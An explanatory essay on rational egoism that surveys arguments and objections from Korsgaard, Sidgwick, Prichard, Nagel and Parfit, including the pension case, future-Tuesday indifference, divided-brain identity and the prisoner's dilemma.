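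Korsgaard concludes that egoists must claim directly that maximum satisfaction is each person's good, and that desires which conflict with it have no authority. She admits that this position is logically unassailable, but adds that all dogmatic positions are. It also isn't clear what the egoist wants to maximize. Against the view that it is the feeling of satisfaction, she gives a counterexample that John Rawls used in his classes. The devil offers a choice to a man leaving for war. Either his family will thrive while he hears that they are miserable, or they will be miserable while he hears that they are thriving. He will forget the conversation either way. The second option gives him more satisfaction, but he loves his family, so it would be very strange to say that reason requires him to choose it.

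A defender of maximizing can best reply by rejecting the second step. Most people have more than one end, so taking the means to their ends must include arranging those means sensibly. Suppose a woman wants to visit her brother and go to a concert. She can do both if she takes the train, but driving would make her miss the concert. Driving would get her to her brother, but it is a mistake if she has no other reason to drive. We can criticize that choice without supposing that she also wants maximum satisfaction as a third end. Korsgaard accepts much of this. She thinks reason requires people to consider how pursuing one project affects their others, and she calls this the requirement of balancing.

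The addict is a harder case because he can't have everything he wants. Korsgaard objects that balancing doesn't always mean adding up weights. The addict might think, for example, that a promise to his daughter comes before any amount of pleasure. A defender of maximizing can answer that in decision theory the weights come from the agent's own preferences over lotteries and don't have to be feelings of different intensity. The defender must then also defend the continuity axiom, which rules out giving the promise absolute priority. Maximizing utility means acting on the agent's preferences, so if the addict prefers, all things considered, to stay sober and takes the heroin anyway, he has acted irrationally by his own standards. Economists who infer preferences from behavior can't say this, because they would have to conclude that he preferred the heroin.

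This reply shows that the instrumental theory can include a requirement to maximize utility. But the requirement does not support egoism, because the preferences can be about anything. An addict who prefers heroin to his job and his daughter, even when he is thinking clearly, satisfies the requirement by taking the drug. To criticize him, the egoist needs a further premise, perhaps that his future desires count as much as his present ones.

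### Is it arbitrary to favor oneself?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that egoists face the question of why each of them should give special treatment to one person, themselves. We would ask a similar question of someone who claimed that we ought to promote the welfare of blue-eyed people and nobody else. Unless they could say what is so special about blue eyes, their claim would seem arbitrary.

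An egoist might answer that preferences can justify a distinction. If I like anchovies and hate broccoli, it isn't arbitrary for me to buy anchovies, and most people care more about themselves than about strangers. But liking blue-eyed people would not justify the rule about blue eyes, so the egoist has to explain why preferences justify one distinction and not the other. The answer also fails for anyone who doesn't care most about their own welfare. If preferences justify favoring someone, Kravinsky was justified in favoring the stranger, so the answer defends the instrumental theory rather than egoism.

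The reply from common sense is stronger. We ask people to justify caring about eye color, but we don't usually ask them to justify caring about themselves, so perhaps the distinction between oneself and others needs no further defense. But common sense treats other distinctions the same way. If a father pays for his daughter's education and not for a stranger's, few people would ask for more justification than "she's my daughter". Sidgwick thought that the point of view of a family or a country was arbitrary, while those of an individual and of complete impartiality were not, but it is hard to see why. If it matters that I am a separate individual, it may also matter that I belong to a family. And if impartiality is better because it makes no distinctions, that is also an objection to egoism.

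G. E. Moore tried to prove that egoism contradicts itself. An egoist says that he ought to maximize his own good but denies that other people ought to maximize it. Moore took "my good" to mean that it is good that I have something. He argued that if it is good that I have it, everyone ought to help me get it, which the egoist denies. As Shaver explains, the egoist can avoid the contradiction by talking about his happiness instead of his good. He can also deny that everyone ought to promote whatever is good, as many opponents of egoism do. H. A. Prichard, for example, thought that a son could be right to help his own father even if he could do more good for somebody else. Anyone who agrees can't object to egoists merely for thinking that it matters whose good it is.

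A related argument is more plausible than Moore's. When I have a toothache, my reason to stop it seems to be how much it hurts, not the fact that it is mine. Someone else's toothache hurts in the same way, so I seem to have some reason to stop that too. This would be enough to refute rational egoism, though it doesn't show that I have as much reason to help others as to help myself.

### The drowning child

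Prichard argued that egoists give the wrong reason even when they recommend the right act. Most people think they ought to keep a promise because they made it. If an egoist proved that keeping promises always benefits the person who keeps them, that wouldn't show that most people are right about why they ought to do so. The egoist's point that rescuers usually benefit from the rescue as well fails for the same reason.

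Prichard overstated his case by claiming that self-interest is irrelevant to what one ought to do. That may be true of moral duty, but rational egoism is not a theory of moral duty. If I rescue a swimmer for a reward, the reward is a reason of some kind. A. C. Ewing gave a better version of the objection. According to Shaver, Ewing accepted that people have reason to promote their own happiness but denied that they have no other reasons. The egoist has to say that a child's need, by itself, gives a passerby no reason to help, not even one weaker than the reason to keep a sleeve dry. Ewing also suggested that egoism attracts philosophers because they would like to explain everything with one principle, and since self-interest obviously provides some reasons, they are tempted to conclude that it provides all of them.

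E. F. Carritt made a similar point with more ordinary examples. A man who at the moment wants a second pint of beer more than his own happiness might agree that he ought to pursue his happiness instead. But if he wants the welfare of his children or the progress of science more than his own happiness, it will be hard to convince him that he is making the same kind of mistake.

Egoists who count virtue as part of a person's own good can say that rescuing the child is in itself good for the rescuer. Ewing replied that a man who made every decision by considering its effect on his own character would be a prig, not a saint. This reply applies only to people who think virtue provides reasons because it benefits them. Someone who thinks the child's need is a reason, and that responding to it is also part of a good life, is no longer a rational egoist.

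An egoist can complain that this objection begs the question by assuming that the child's need is a reason, which egoists deny. Shaver answers that Prichard was mainly arguing with people who wanted egoism to support ordinary moral beliefs, including beliefs about why we should help. An egoist who is willing to reject those beliefs can avoid this answer, but then needs an argument that most people are wrong about something they are very confident of. *Discrediting Egoism* (Sanford 2021) likewise tries to show how implausible egoism is rather than refute it on its own terms. This aim seems reasonable because, although a committed egoist may not change his mind, everyone else can ask whether any premise in favor of egoism is as certain as the claim that a drowning child's need matters. The attempts to derive egoism from psychology and from the instrumental principle have not supplied such a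 premise.

Disagreement is a more serious problem than circularity. If two people are equally likely to be right and they disagree, perhaps both should suspend judgment. Alison Hills argues that this applies to egoists but not to defenders of morality. She thinks egoists are trying to know something, while moral thinkers mainly want to be able to work out true moral conclusions for themselves, which they can't do by deferring to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people care more about doing the right thing than about working it out. If a machine gave the right answer to every moral question, and I could be sure of acting rightly only by using it, I ought to use it. A simpler answer is that few people deny that others' needs give them reasons. Utilitarians and followers of Kant disagree about why we should help, but they agree that we should, and that the child's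 death would be bad.

### Did evolution make egoism seem true?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) try to settle Sidgwick's conflict by explaining why egoism seems self-evident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument of this kind in four steps:

1. Believing in rational egoism helps people to survive and reproduce, whether or not it is true.
2. So people would find egoism convincing even if it were false, and the fact that they find it convincing is no evidence for it.
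3. Some other beliefs about what we ought to do, such as utilitarianism, don't help people to survive and reproduce.
4. So the fact that people find utilitarianism convincing can still be evidence for it.

Without the last two steps, the argument would not favor benevolence over egoism.

Roger Crisp objects to the first step. Looking after their relatives is what helps people pass on their genes, and this can be very different from looking after themselves. Suppose a mother can save her three children from a fire only by dying. A kin altruist, who thinks that people ought to help their relatives, might say that she should save them whether or not she cares about them. According to egoism, she should save them only if surviving would be even worse for her than dying. So if evolution has influenced our beliefs about what we ought to do, we would expect most people to believe in kin altruism.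 This is closer to what we find, since very few people accept rational egoism, while many think that they should give special weight to people close to them.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that egoism and kin altruism recommend very similar acts, and that utilitarianism is much further from both. But it isn't clear why this similarity should matter. Discrediting kin altruism would undermine egoism if egoists had inferred egoism from it, but it is hard to see how anyone could infer "look after only yourself" from "look after your family".

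The argument may also discredit the belief that pain is bad, which utilitarians need as much as egoists do, because that belief probably helps people to survive. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that people avoid pain without any belief about its value, so the belief gives them no advantage. But the same is true of egoism. Hungry people look for food whether or not they think reason requires them to pursue their own good, so it is doubtful that believing in rational egoism would have helped anyone's ancestors to survive.

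## Present desires, a whole life, and whether goals can be irrational

A rational egoist has to claim that an addict's future desires count as much as his present ones in order to criticize him for preferring heroin even when he is thinking clearly. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that egoists are badly placed to defend this claim. Rational egoism has two rivals. It demands less than morality, which requires people to give weight to everyone's good, and more than the present-aim theory, according to which each person has most reason to do what would best satisfy his or her present desires. Egoists have usually argued with one rival at a time, and their arguments against either tend to help the other.

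### Three versions of the present-aim theory

The simplest version of the instrumental theory of rationality counts only the preferences a person has at the time of acting. Instrumental goals don't count separately. If a man wants to join a library only to meet a beautiful librarian, and a friend introduces them, it doesn't matter that he never joins. Stronger desires count for more, but several weaker ones can together outweigh the strongest.

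The deliberative version considers what the person would want after thinking clearly, with knowledge of the relevant facts and without distorting influences. On this version, the woman who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink what is in the bottle.

Parfit prefers a critical version. It adds that even a clear-headed and well-informed person can have irrational desires, and that these give no good reason for acting. By "irrational" he means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. Some desires may also be rationally required. If concern for the needs of others is one of them, someone who doesn't care about a drowning child still has a reason to save the child. Within these limits, people have most reason to do what best satisfies their present desires.

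Any theory of rationality can take this form. We get the instrumental theory if we add that no desire is irrational or required, and rational egoism if we add that reason requires everyone to care about their own welfare more than about anything else. Parfit regards this breadth as an advantage because it makes the assumptions of each theory easier to see, though it might also make the critical version seem empty.

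To test what egoism assumes, Parfit imagines choosing a painful death that will save several other people. He knows the facts, and saving them is what he most wants to do. If he refused, he would feel no remorse, and the rest of his life would be well worth living. So his death is a real sacrifice, and an egoist has to call it irrational. But it is irrational only if caring most about several other lives is less rational than caring most about one's own. Parfit thinks that caring most about the others is no less rational. He says the same of an artist's desire to create a masterpiece and a scientist's desire to make a great discovery. He admits that he can't prove this, so the argument has much the same strength and limits as Ewing's point about the drowning child.

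In *Why Should I Be Moral?*, Hooker (1986) challenges some of Parfit's arguments and rejects the present-aim theory too. Hooker argues that moral requirements give people reasons for acting whatever they want now, though he reluctantly concludes that these reasons are not always the strongest. This is a serious objection to the instrumental version, but it is less clear that it refutes the critical version, which can include the claim that reason requires people to care about morality.

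### The pension case

The theories also disagree about people who care only about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose present desires are all self-regarding. She does not want a good pension now, but she knows that she will want one later. Suppose she is 30 and can either pay into a pension or spend the money on sailing.

| | Sailing | Pension |
|---|---|---|
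| Satisfaction of the desires she has at 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Satisfaction of the desires she will have at 70 | 0 | 20 |
| **Welfare over her whole life** | **5** | **20** |

According to rational egoism, she ought to pay into the pension, because 20 is more than 5. According to the instrumental version of the present-aim theory, she has most reason to go sailing, because the pension does nothing for the desires she has now. She is not mistaken about the facts. Like the father who died to send his sons to college, she knows she would have other desires later, but they don't move her now.

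People can care now about what happens to them later, so the present-aim theory does not imply that everyone should live for the moment. If the woman cared about her welfare at 70 a tenth as much as about her welfare today, the pension would be worth 2 to her, and she would still have most reason to sail. If she cared half as much, it would be worth 10, and she would have most reason to save.

Parfit uses a more extreme case to distinguish the present-aim theory from the view that people should care only about their present state of mind. A man is in agony that will end for good in a minute if he does nothing. He can press a button to stop it at once, but it will then return within a few minutes and last for 50 years. A view that requires him to press the button is absurd. The present-aim theory does not require this if he cares about the next 50 years, and the critical version can count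 him as irrational if he doesn't care.

The pension case also shows that egoism needs a justification. Egoism requires the woman to give up what she wants now for something she does not yet care about, which the present-aim theory does not require. Egoists therefore can't rely, as they often do, on the claim that egoism is the minimal theory of rationality and that only moralists have to justify anything more.

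### If it matters who, why not when?

Egoism is neutral between the different times in a person's life, but it is not neutral between people. Parfit argues that this combination is hard to defend:

1. The egoist has to explain to the woman why her desires at 70 should count now. The obvious explanation is that it doesn't matter when a benefit comes, only how large it is.
2. But if only the size of a benefit matters, it doesn't matter who gets it either. This is what an impartial moralist believes, and it is fatal to egoism.
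3. To resist the moralist, the egoist can say that he is not asking what is best from everyone's point of view. He is asking what *he* has reason to do.
4. The woman can then say that she is not asking what is best from the point of view of her whole life. She is asking what she has reason to do *now*.
5. The word "I" refers to one person among many, much as "now" refers to one time among many. If reasons can depend on who is choosing, they can also depend on when that person is choosing.

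Under egoism, what a person has reason to do depends on who benefits but not on when. An impartial moral theory holds that neither makes a difference, and the present-aim theory holds that both do. Sidgwick came close to seeing the problem with egoism's unequal treatment of persons and times. After asking why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, he asked, "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?"

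In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit has an egoist argue with a man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is near. Proximus often postpones a pain knowing that this will make it much worse. The egoist objects that a pain is no less painful for being further away. Proximus agrees, but answers that a pain is no less painful for being someone else's. The egoist may reply that someone else's pain doesn't hurt him, whereas Proximus's later pain will hurt Proximus. That is true, but although it shows that a difference in time is not a difference between people, it doesn't show that only one of these differences matters.

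Parfit doubts that timing is irrelevant, though an egoist might say this is obvious, because of how people feel about pain that is over. He imagines a patient waking up in a hospital that performs a safe but very painful operation without anesthetic, and then gives patients a drug to make them forget it. The nurse can't remember whether this patient had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, though their lives would then contain nine more hours of pain. If this preference is reasonable, timing can matter.

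A prisoner who can't avoid being tortured this afternoon does not feel as relieved as if the torture were already over, so people don't seem to care less about past pain just because they can't do anything about it. People also care about some past pains. Parfit says that he would be deeply distressed to learn that his mother had suffered for months before she died. If an egoist defends the patient's relief by claiming that past suffering doesn't matter, this distress would be irrational.

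An egoist could limit the claim to choices, since nobody ever has to choose between a past pain and a future one. That would preserve the advice about pensions, but the egoist would still have to explain why a difference that can reasonably affect what people hope for can't reasonably affect what they choose.

A better reply is that times and persons differ in a way that matters. The woman's old age will one day be "now" for her, but a stranger will never be "me". Parfit admits that this has some force, but he denies that it saves egoism. The critical version of the present-aim theory can include a requirement to care equally about all the parts of one's own life, which would make Proximus irrational. But this requirement doesn't imply that people must care about their own lives more than about anything else, so the man who dies to save several others could still be rational. This answer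 seems right, because even a complete defense of neutrality between times wouldn't justify putting oneself first.

### Nagel on prudence

Thomas Nagel tried to show that people can't rationally ignore their future reasons. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, sets out the argument from Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If reasons come only from present desires, the woman may have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want. She may even have a reason to do what she will later have a reason to undo. To make sure her money goes on sailing, she might put it all into a boat on terms that forbid her to sell, so that she can't use the money for a pension at 45. In a passage that Parfit quotes, Nagel complains that such a person has to lay "traps and insurmountable obstacles in the way of my future self". He thought that anyone who reasons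 like this treats her future self as less real than her present one.

Nagel's alternative is that reasons are timeless. If the woman will have a reason to want money at 70, she already has a reason to provide it. This supports saving for old age, but it doesn't support egoism. Nagel thought that the only reasons which avoid these absurdities might be those of a universal morality, which everyone shares. In that case strangers' needs would give the woman reasons as well. As Parfit points out, Nagel's argument, if it succeeds, defeats egoism and the present-aim theory together. (Nagel later accepted that some reasons can depend on who one is.)

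Parfit does not think it succeeds against the present-aim theory. Egoism can also give one person a reason to do what another has a reason to undo, as when two people want the last seat at a hockey game, and egoists don't regard this as a contradiction. Similarly, the woman can have conflicting reasons at 30 and at 70 without being inconsistent. If one person prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, none of them is irrational. One person can also have these three preferences in different years without being irrational.

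MacIntosh defends desire-based reasons differently, by arguing that a person's existing preferences limit which new ones she can rationally acquire. Usually the best way to get what one wants is to keep wanting it, so a rational person does. But sometimes wanting something makes it harder to get. A man who looks unattractive because he wants so much to attract women has a reason to stop wanting it. Either way, later preferences serve the earlier ones, so the conflicts between them can't be absurd in the way Nagel describes. MacIntosh adds that requiring more prudence than this would disrespect the reasons people have now.

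This reply works better for ideal agents than for people who grow old. The woman will come to want a pension because she is tired and can't work as much, not because wanting one serves her love of sailing. If nothing she wants at 30 gives her a reason to save, MacIntosh's theory doesn't seem to give her one either. Anyone who agreed with Nagel that this was absurd will probably still think so.

### The divided brain

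Egoists also assume that a person has a special reason to care about someone in the future only if they will be the same person. Parfit challenges this with a thought experiment. Suppose that surgeons move a man's brain into the body of his identical twin. Whoever wakes up will have the man's memories, character and plans, so the man seems to have survived. People have also survived strokes and injuries that disabled half of the brain, so the man would presumably survive if surgeons moved only half of his brain and destroyed the rest.

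Now suppose that he is one of three identical triplets, and surgeons put half of his brain into each of his brothers' bodies. Two people wake up, and each remembers the man's life and believes that he is the man. They can't both be him, because they are different people who may go on to live at opposite ends of the Earth. He can't be just one of them, because nothing favors either. Parfit concludes that he is neither. (Surgeons can't do this, and perhaps never will, because it would mean dividing the lower brain. But some patients have had two separate streams of consciousness after surgeons disconnected the halves of their brains.)

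This outcome hardly seems as bad for the man as death. He would have survived if either half of the operation had failed, so, as Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The man has as much reason to care about each of these people as he would have had to care about one of them alone. Since he is neither of them, this reason must come from his psychological relations to them, not from being the same person.

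These relations are connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of such links. Connectedness usually weakens over the decades, and Parfit argues that people can rationally care less about parts of their future to which they are less connected. Suppose the woman at 30 is only a fifth as connected to herself at 70 as she is to herself next month, and she cares about her old age in proportion. The pension is then worth 4 to her and sailing is worth 5, so she can rationally sail. Parfit gives no such formula, and he admits that his view still needs an account of when a discount is too steep.

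An egoist might reply that all the parts of the woman's future are equally parts of *her* future. Parfit compares this to saying that a man's cousins are just as much his relatives as his children are. In one sense they are, but he can still leave more money to his children.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a more difficult objection. Parfit had argued that if an important relation holds to a lesser degree, it can't be irrational to think it less important. Kagan pointed out that this begs the question, because the relation between a person's present and future might be an exception. Parfit agreed that this argument was bad. He replaced it with the direct claim that if connectedness is one of only two reasons for caring about one's future, it can't be irrational to care less when there is much less connectedness. Many people will find this plausible, but egoists can deny it.

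They can also say that only continuity matters. Suppose that at 70 the woman remembers much of her life at 50, and at 50 she remembered much of her life at 30, but at 70 she remembers hardly anything from 30. Few direct links connect her at 30 and at 70, but the chain is unbroken. If continuity is enough for special concern, she has the same reason to care about every part of her life. This view also fits the divided brain, because both of the people who wake up are continuous with the original man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to David Brink, Mark Johnston and Alison Hills for this and other worries about Parfit's argument.

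Parfit replies that hardly anyone thinks only continuity matters. If each day's memories lasted for just a day or two, the chain would still be unbroken, but most people would hate to lose their memories like that. They would also hate to gradually stop loving everyone they now love, even though that wouldn't break the chain either. However, these examples may show only that people value their memories and attachments, not that they have less reason to fear pain after losing them. Parfit himself calls it controversial to claim that people can ignore future pain if amnesia will separate it from the rest of their lives.

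Some young people worry about becoming someone they would dislike, and see no special reason to care about that future person. Others do care, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that arguments from these intuitions are indecisive. So the divided-brain case gives good reason to doubt that identity itself is what matters, but it doesn't show that the woman may discount her old age.

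### Scratched fingers and future Tuesdays

If Hume was right, it is a mistake even to ask whether the woman *ought* to care about her old age. He wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratch on the finger does nothing "contrary to reason". He said the same of people who ruin themselves to spare a stranger some slight discomfort, and of people who prefer what they admit is the lesser good for themselves. The last example directly contradicts rational egoism. Hume thought reasoning is concerned only with truth and falsity, and desires can't be true or false. They can be unreasonable only when they depend on a false belief, as the desire to drink from the bottle of petrol does.

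Parfit answers that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. When people want something, their reason is usually a fact about the thing rather than the desire itself. They read a book because it is witty, or help someone because that person needs help. A desire is irrational if nothing about its object makes it worth wanting, and even more irrational if its object is worth avoiding.

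Few real desires are irrational in this sense. Some people love cold showers and some can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk, and neither are making a mistake. Nagel imagines a person who, for no reason, wants there to be parsley on the moon, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. Even the urge to jump off a cliff makes some sense if the person longs to soar through the air.

Parfit had to invent a clear case of an irrational pattern of desires. A man cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as real and just as much his own, and that Tuesday is merely a name on the calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks the man is irrational because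 he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

Parfit makes a similar criticism of a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, because half of three is less than two. Nobody draws the line exactly there, but many people care less about pain the further away it is. This gradual discounting may be easier to defend, since it doesn't depend on an arbitrary date.

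A Humean can defend the man who ignores Tuesdays by pointing out that his preferences are strange but coherent, and that he isn't confused about anything. On any given day, he can rank his possible futures by how much pain they contain, not counting pain on future Tuesdays. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it can also satisfy the axioms about lotteries.

A critic might object that he can be exploited. On Sunday he would pay $20 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay $20 to move it back, leaving him $40 poorer with his original appointment. But anyone whose preferences change over time can lose money this way. Parfit describes a person who in March prefers a larger reward in June to a smaller one in May, but at the end of April prefers the smaller one. A Humean would advise such people to plan around the change. For example, the man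 could look on Sunday for a surgeon who doesn't allow patients to reschedule. He would be setting the kind of trap for his future self that Nagel found absurd, but at every moment he would be acting consistently on what he wanted.

So the man is coherent, and he isn't irrational on the instrumental theory. But this does not answer Parfit's criticism that the day of the week is no reason to choose agony. A deliberative theorist can't easily avoid the problem by saying that the man would stop being indifferent if he thought clearly. That may be false if it is a prediction, and if it is true by definition, the theorist has already decided that the indifference is irrational. Humeans have to accept that he could be rational, which many people will see as a reason to reject Hume's view.

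Rejecting Hume's view does not lead to egoism. The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays accepts greater pain for nothing worth having. The man who dies to save several others also accepts pain, but he has a good reason.

### Is it irrational not to care about one's own future?

If we shouldn't ignore a pain just because it will come on a Tuesday, it seems we shouldn't ignore one just because it will come in 40 years. So the woman who goes sailing needs a better justification than timing. She might say that she has little in common with the person she will be at 70. If Parfit is right about connectedness, this could be a good justification, and her choice might not be irrational.

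Parfit still thinks such choices can be criticized. He considers a boy who starts smoking although he knows that it may give him a painful death 50 years later. The boy cares about his future self no more than he would care about a friend's elderly parent. Parfit suggests that the boy is acting *morally* wrongly, because people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. He recognizes that this view would greatly change how many people think of morality and would strengthen the case for stopping people from harming themselves. It would also mean that some complaints that seem to be about a person's rationality are partly about how that person treats someone else.

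The table compares three people who know the facts, think clearly and do what they most want. The one who gives her pension money to strangers is worse off over her whole life as a result.

| Theory | Sailing for pleasure instead of saving | Giving one's pension money to strangers | Choosing agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory, instrumental or deliberative version | Rational | Rational | Rational |
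| Critical version that requires equal concern for all of one's life | Irrational | Rational | Irrational |
| Critical version that allows less concern where connectedness is weaker | Rational, unless the discount is too steep | Rational | Irrational, since connectedness hardly changes in a day |
| Rational egoism | Irrational | Irrational | Irrational |
| Nagel's timeless reasons | Irrational | Rational if the strangers' reasons are strong enough | Irrational |

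Kravinsky, who kept nothing for his retirement, belongs in the middle column. If he had not cared whether he would be poor at 80, he would be open to the same criticism as the woman who goes sailing. But he said he would accept poverty to go on giving, and a person can say that and still care about being poor. Only rational egoism implies that he was irrational just because he cared more about other people.

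## Whether pursuing self-interest defeats itself

People who care about each other sometimes end up better off than people who care only about themselves, even if we measure each person's welfare as an egoist would. Some philosophers have concluded that rational egoism fails by its own standard.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known example comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In Parfit's version, the police question two people separately about a crime they committed together. Each gets 10 years in prison if both confess, and two years if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 12 years. Confessing therefore takes two years off a prisoner's own sentence, whatever the other does. So two prisoners who care only about their own sentences will both confess, and each will serve 10 years instead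 of two.

Many other situations have the same structure. Suppose two strangers, Ruth and Omar, fish the same lake for one season and will never meet again. Each can cooperate by taking a small catch or defect by taking a large one, and neither can see what the other does. The numbers in the table are units of welfare.

| | Omar cooperates | Omar defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth cooperates** | 3 each | Ruth 0, Omar 5 |
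| **Ruth defects** | Ruth 5, Omar 0 | 1 each |

If Omar cooperates, Ruth gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists call an option dominant when it is better for the person who chooses it, no matter what the others do. Defecting is therefore dominant for Ruth if she cares only about her own welfare, and the same is true of Omar. So two egoists will get 1 each, although they could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

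This reasoning assumes that neither person's choice affects the other's. Parfit thinks this is seldom true of two people in ordinary life. If Ruth and Omar expected to share the lake again next year, Ruth might lose Omar's cooperation later by taking a large catch now. But the assumption is often true of large groups. One commuter's choice between driving and taking the bus has almost no effect on what thousands of others do. Each commuter gets to work faster by driving, but if everyone drives, they all travel more slowly than if they had all taken the bus.

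A government can sometimes remove the dilemma by fining people who take large catches. If the fine reduces their welfare by f units, defecting brings 5 − f or 1 − f instead of 5 or 1. Cooperating is dominant, even for egoists, when f is greater than 2. But somebody has to campaign for the fine, and in a large group each person may do better by leaving that to others. Parfit concludes that such solutions often depend on some people who are willing to do their share even though it makes them worse off.

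### When caring about others helps

The dilemma also disappears if Ruth and Omar care enough about each other. Suppose that each player's utility is his or her own welfare plus a times the other's, where a is 0 for an egoist and 1 for someone who cares about both equally. Ruth's utilities are then:

| | Omar cooperates | Omar defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth cooperates** | 3 + 3a | 0 + 5a |
| **Ruth defects** | 5 + 0a | 1 + a |

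If Omar cooperates, Ruth prefers to cooperate when 3 + 3a > 5, or a > 2/3. If he defects, she prefers to cooperate when 5a > 1 + a, or a > 1/4. Cooperating is therefore dominant only when a is greater than 2/3. If a is less than 1/4, defecting is still dominant. In between, she prefers to do the opposite of what Omar does.

If a is 0.8 for both of them, they will both cooperate and have a welfare of 3 each. They are better off than two egoists, although neither cooperated in order to be better off. Ruth could have had a welfare of 5 by defecting, so rational egoism still implies that she should have defected. According to the instrumental theory, she was right to cooperate, because cooperating gave her a utility of 5.4 and defecting would have given her 5. (Amartya Sen explains cooperation differently, without assuming that people care about each other's welfare.)

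But unselfish people can face the dilemma too. Suppose Ruth and Omar want nothing for themselves and will give everything they catch to their children. The payoffs in the first table now go to the children, and each parent cares only about their own child. If Ruth defects, her child gets 5 instead of 3 when Omar cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 when he defects. Omar faces the same choice, so both parents defect, and each child gets 1 instead of 3. Parfit points out that something similar can happen to the prisoners' lawyers. If each lawyer chooses what is best for his own client, both clients go to prison for 10 years.

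Even two complete altruists can do badly. Suppose each can either take a benefit of 3 or give the other a benefit of 1, and each cares only about the other. Both will give, and each will get 1 instead of 3. The dilemma arises because the players have different goals, whether or not those goals are selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, both can do better only if each makes the worse choice by their own standard. If both wanted only the largest total welfare, they might still fail to coordinate, but whenever they produced the largest total, each would have made the best choice by that standard.

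### Direct and indirect self-defeat

Parfit distinguishes two ways in which a theory about what to do can defeat itself:

- A theory is *directly* self-defeating for a group when it is certain that, if everyone in the group successfully follows it, they will achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if nobody had followed it.
- A theory is *indirectly* self-defeating for a person when trying to achieve the aims it gives that person makes him or her achieve them less well on the whole.

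The prisoner's dilemma shows that rational egoism can be directly self-defeating for a group. It can't be directly self-defeating for one person, because someone who does what is best for herself can't end up worse off than if she had acted differently. Ruth does better by defecting whatever Omar does. She ends up with 1 instead of 3 because Omar defects too.

Two cooperators might say to two egoists, "You call us irrational, but we're better off than you are." The egoists could answer that each cooperator is better off only because the other cooperated, and would have done even better by defecting. Parfit thinks this answer succeeds. Egoism applies to everybody, but it is a theory about what each individual has reason to do, not about whether everyone will do well if everyone follows it. If Ruth and Omar were choosing which rules schools should teach, then as egoists they should choose rules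 that require cooperation, but that is a different choice from how many fish to catch when nobody is looking.

Egoists who give this answer must let their opponents use it too. For example, the present-aim theory can defeat itself over time, as when someone who never spends energy on tidying up achieves less at every later moment. Parfit is less lenient toward ordinary morality. He thinks cases like the parents' dilemma give us reason to revise the common belief that people should put their own children first, since a moral code is supposed to tell us how we should *all* act.

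### How aiming at one's own good can backfire

Egoism can also be indirectly self-defeating, however many other egoists there are. Parfit has in mind someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him, and who is never mistaken about what that is. Such a person may still be worse off than he would be with a different character. His problem is not that he is bad at pursuing his own interests, as a thief is if the police keep catching him.

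One of Parfit's examples is Kate, a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as possible. She finds her work rewarding because she cares so much about it, but she also works until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. Suppose that her passion gives her 100 units of happiness and her collapses reduce this by 20, leaving her with 80. If she cared much less about her books, she would stop before she collapsed, but the work would bore her and she would have only 50. She could not keep the passion and work less, even if that would be best for her, because someone with that passion would not stop in time.

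In another example, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he can pay her. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying her once he was home would make him worse off, so he knows he wouldn't do it. She can tell, and she leaves him there. He can't solve the problem by deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. If he had been someone who keeps promises, he would have got home.

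Parfit denies that these examples refute egoism. According to egoism, each person should aim for his or her life to go as well as possible. This aim does not require people to become the kind of person who never makes a sacrifice, and if they would be better off with another character, they should acquire it if they can. If a patient dies after refusing a doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, we can't blame the advice.

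Egoism might even imply that people should stop believing in it. Suppose the man in the desert could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that keeping a promise is always rational. He would then have a selfish reason to acquire that belief, perhaps by paying a hypnotist who also made him forget why he had wanted it. This would not show that egoism was false, because the belief could be useful to him even if it were false.

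But Parfit's defense has the odd consequence that the man cannot avoid acting irrationally. Suppose he becomes trustworthy, gets a lift home and pays. According to egoism, changing his character was rational but paying was irrational. If he had not changed, staying as he was would have been irrational. Mintoff (1996), in *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?*, argues that this consequence is a good objection to egoism and that Parfit's replies to it are inadequate.

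One of those replies uses a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Opening it would be dangerous too, because the robber might then kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him insane for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Any plausible theory implies that it was rational to take the drug and that the man acts irrationally while under its influence. So a theory can be correct even if it sometimes implies that people can't avoid acting irrationally.

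Parfit also considers the objection that people can't be required to do what is impossible for them. He answers that only Kate's own desires stop her from working less, and that this isn't the kind of impossibility that excuses people.

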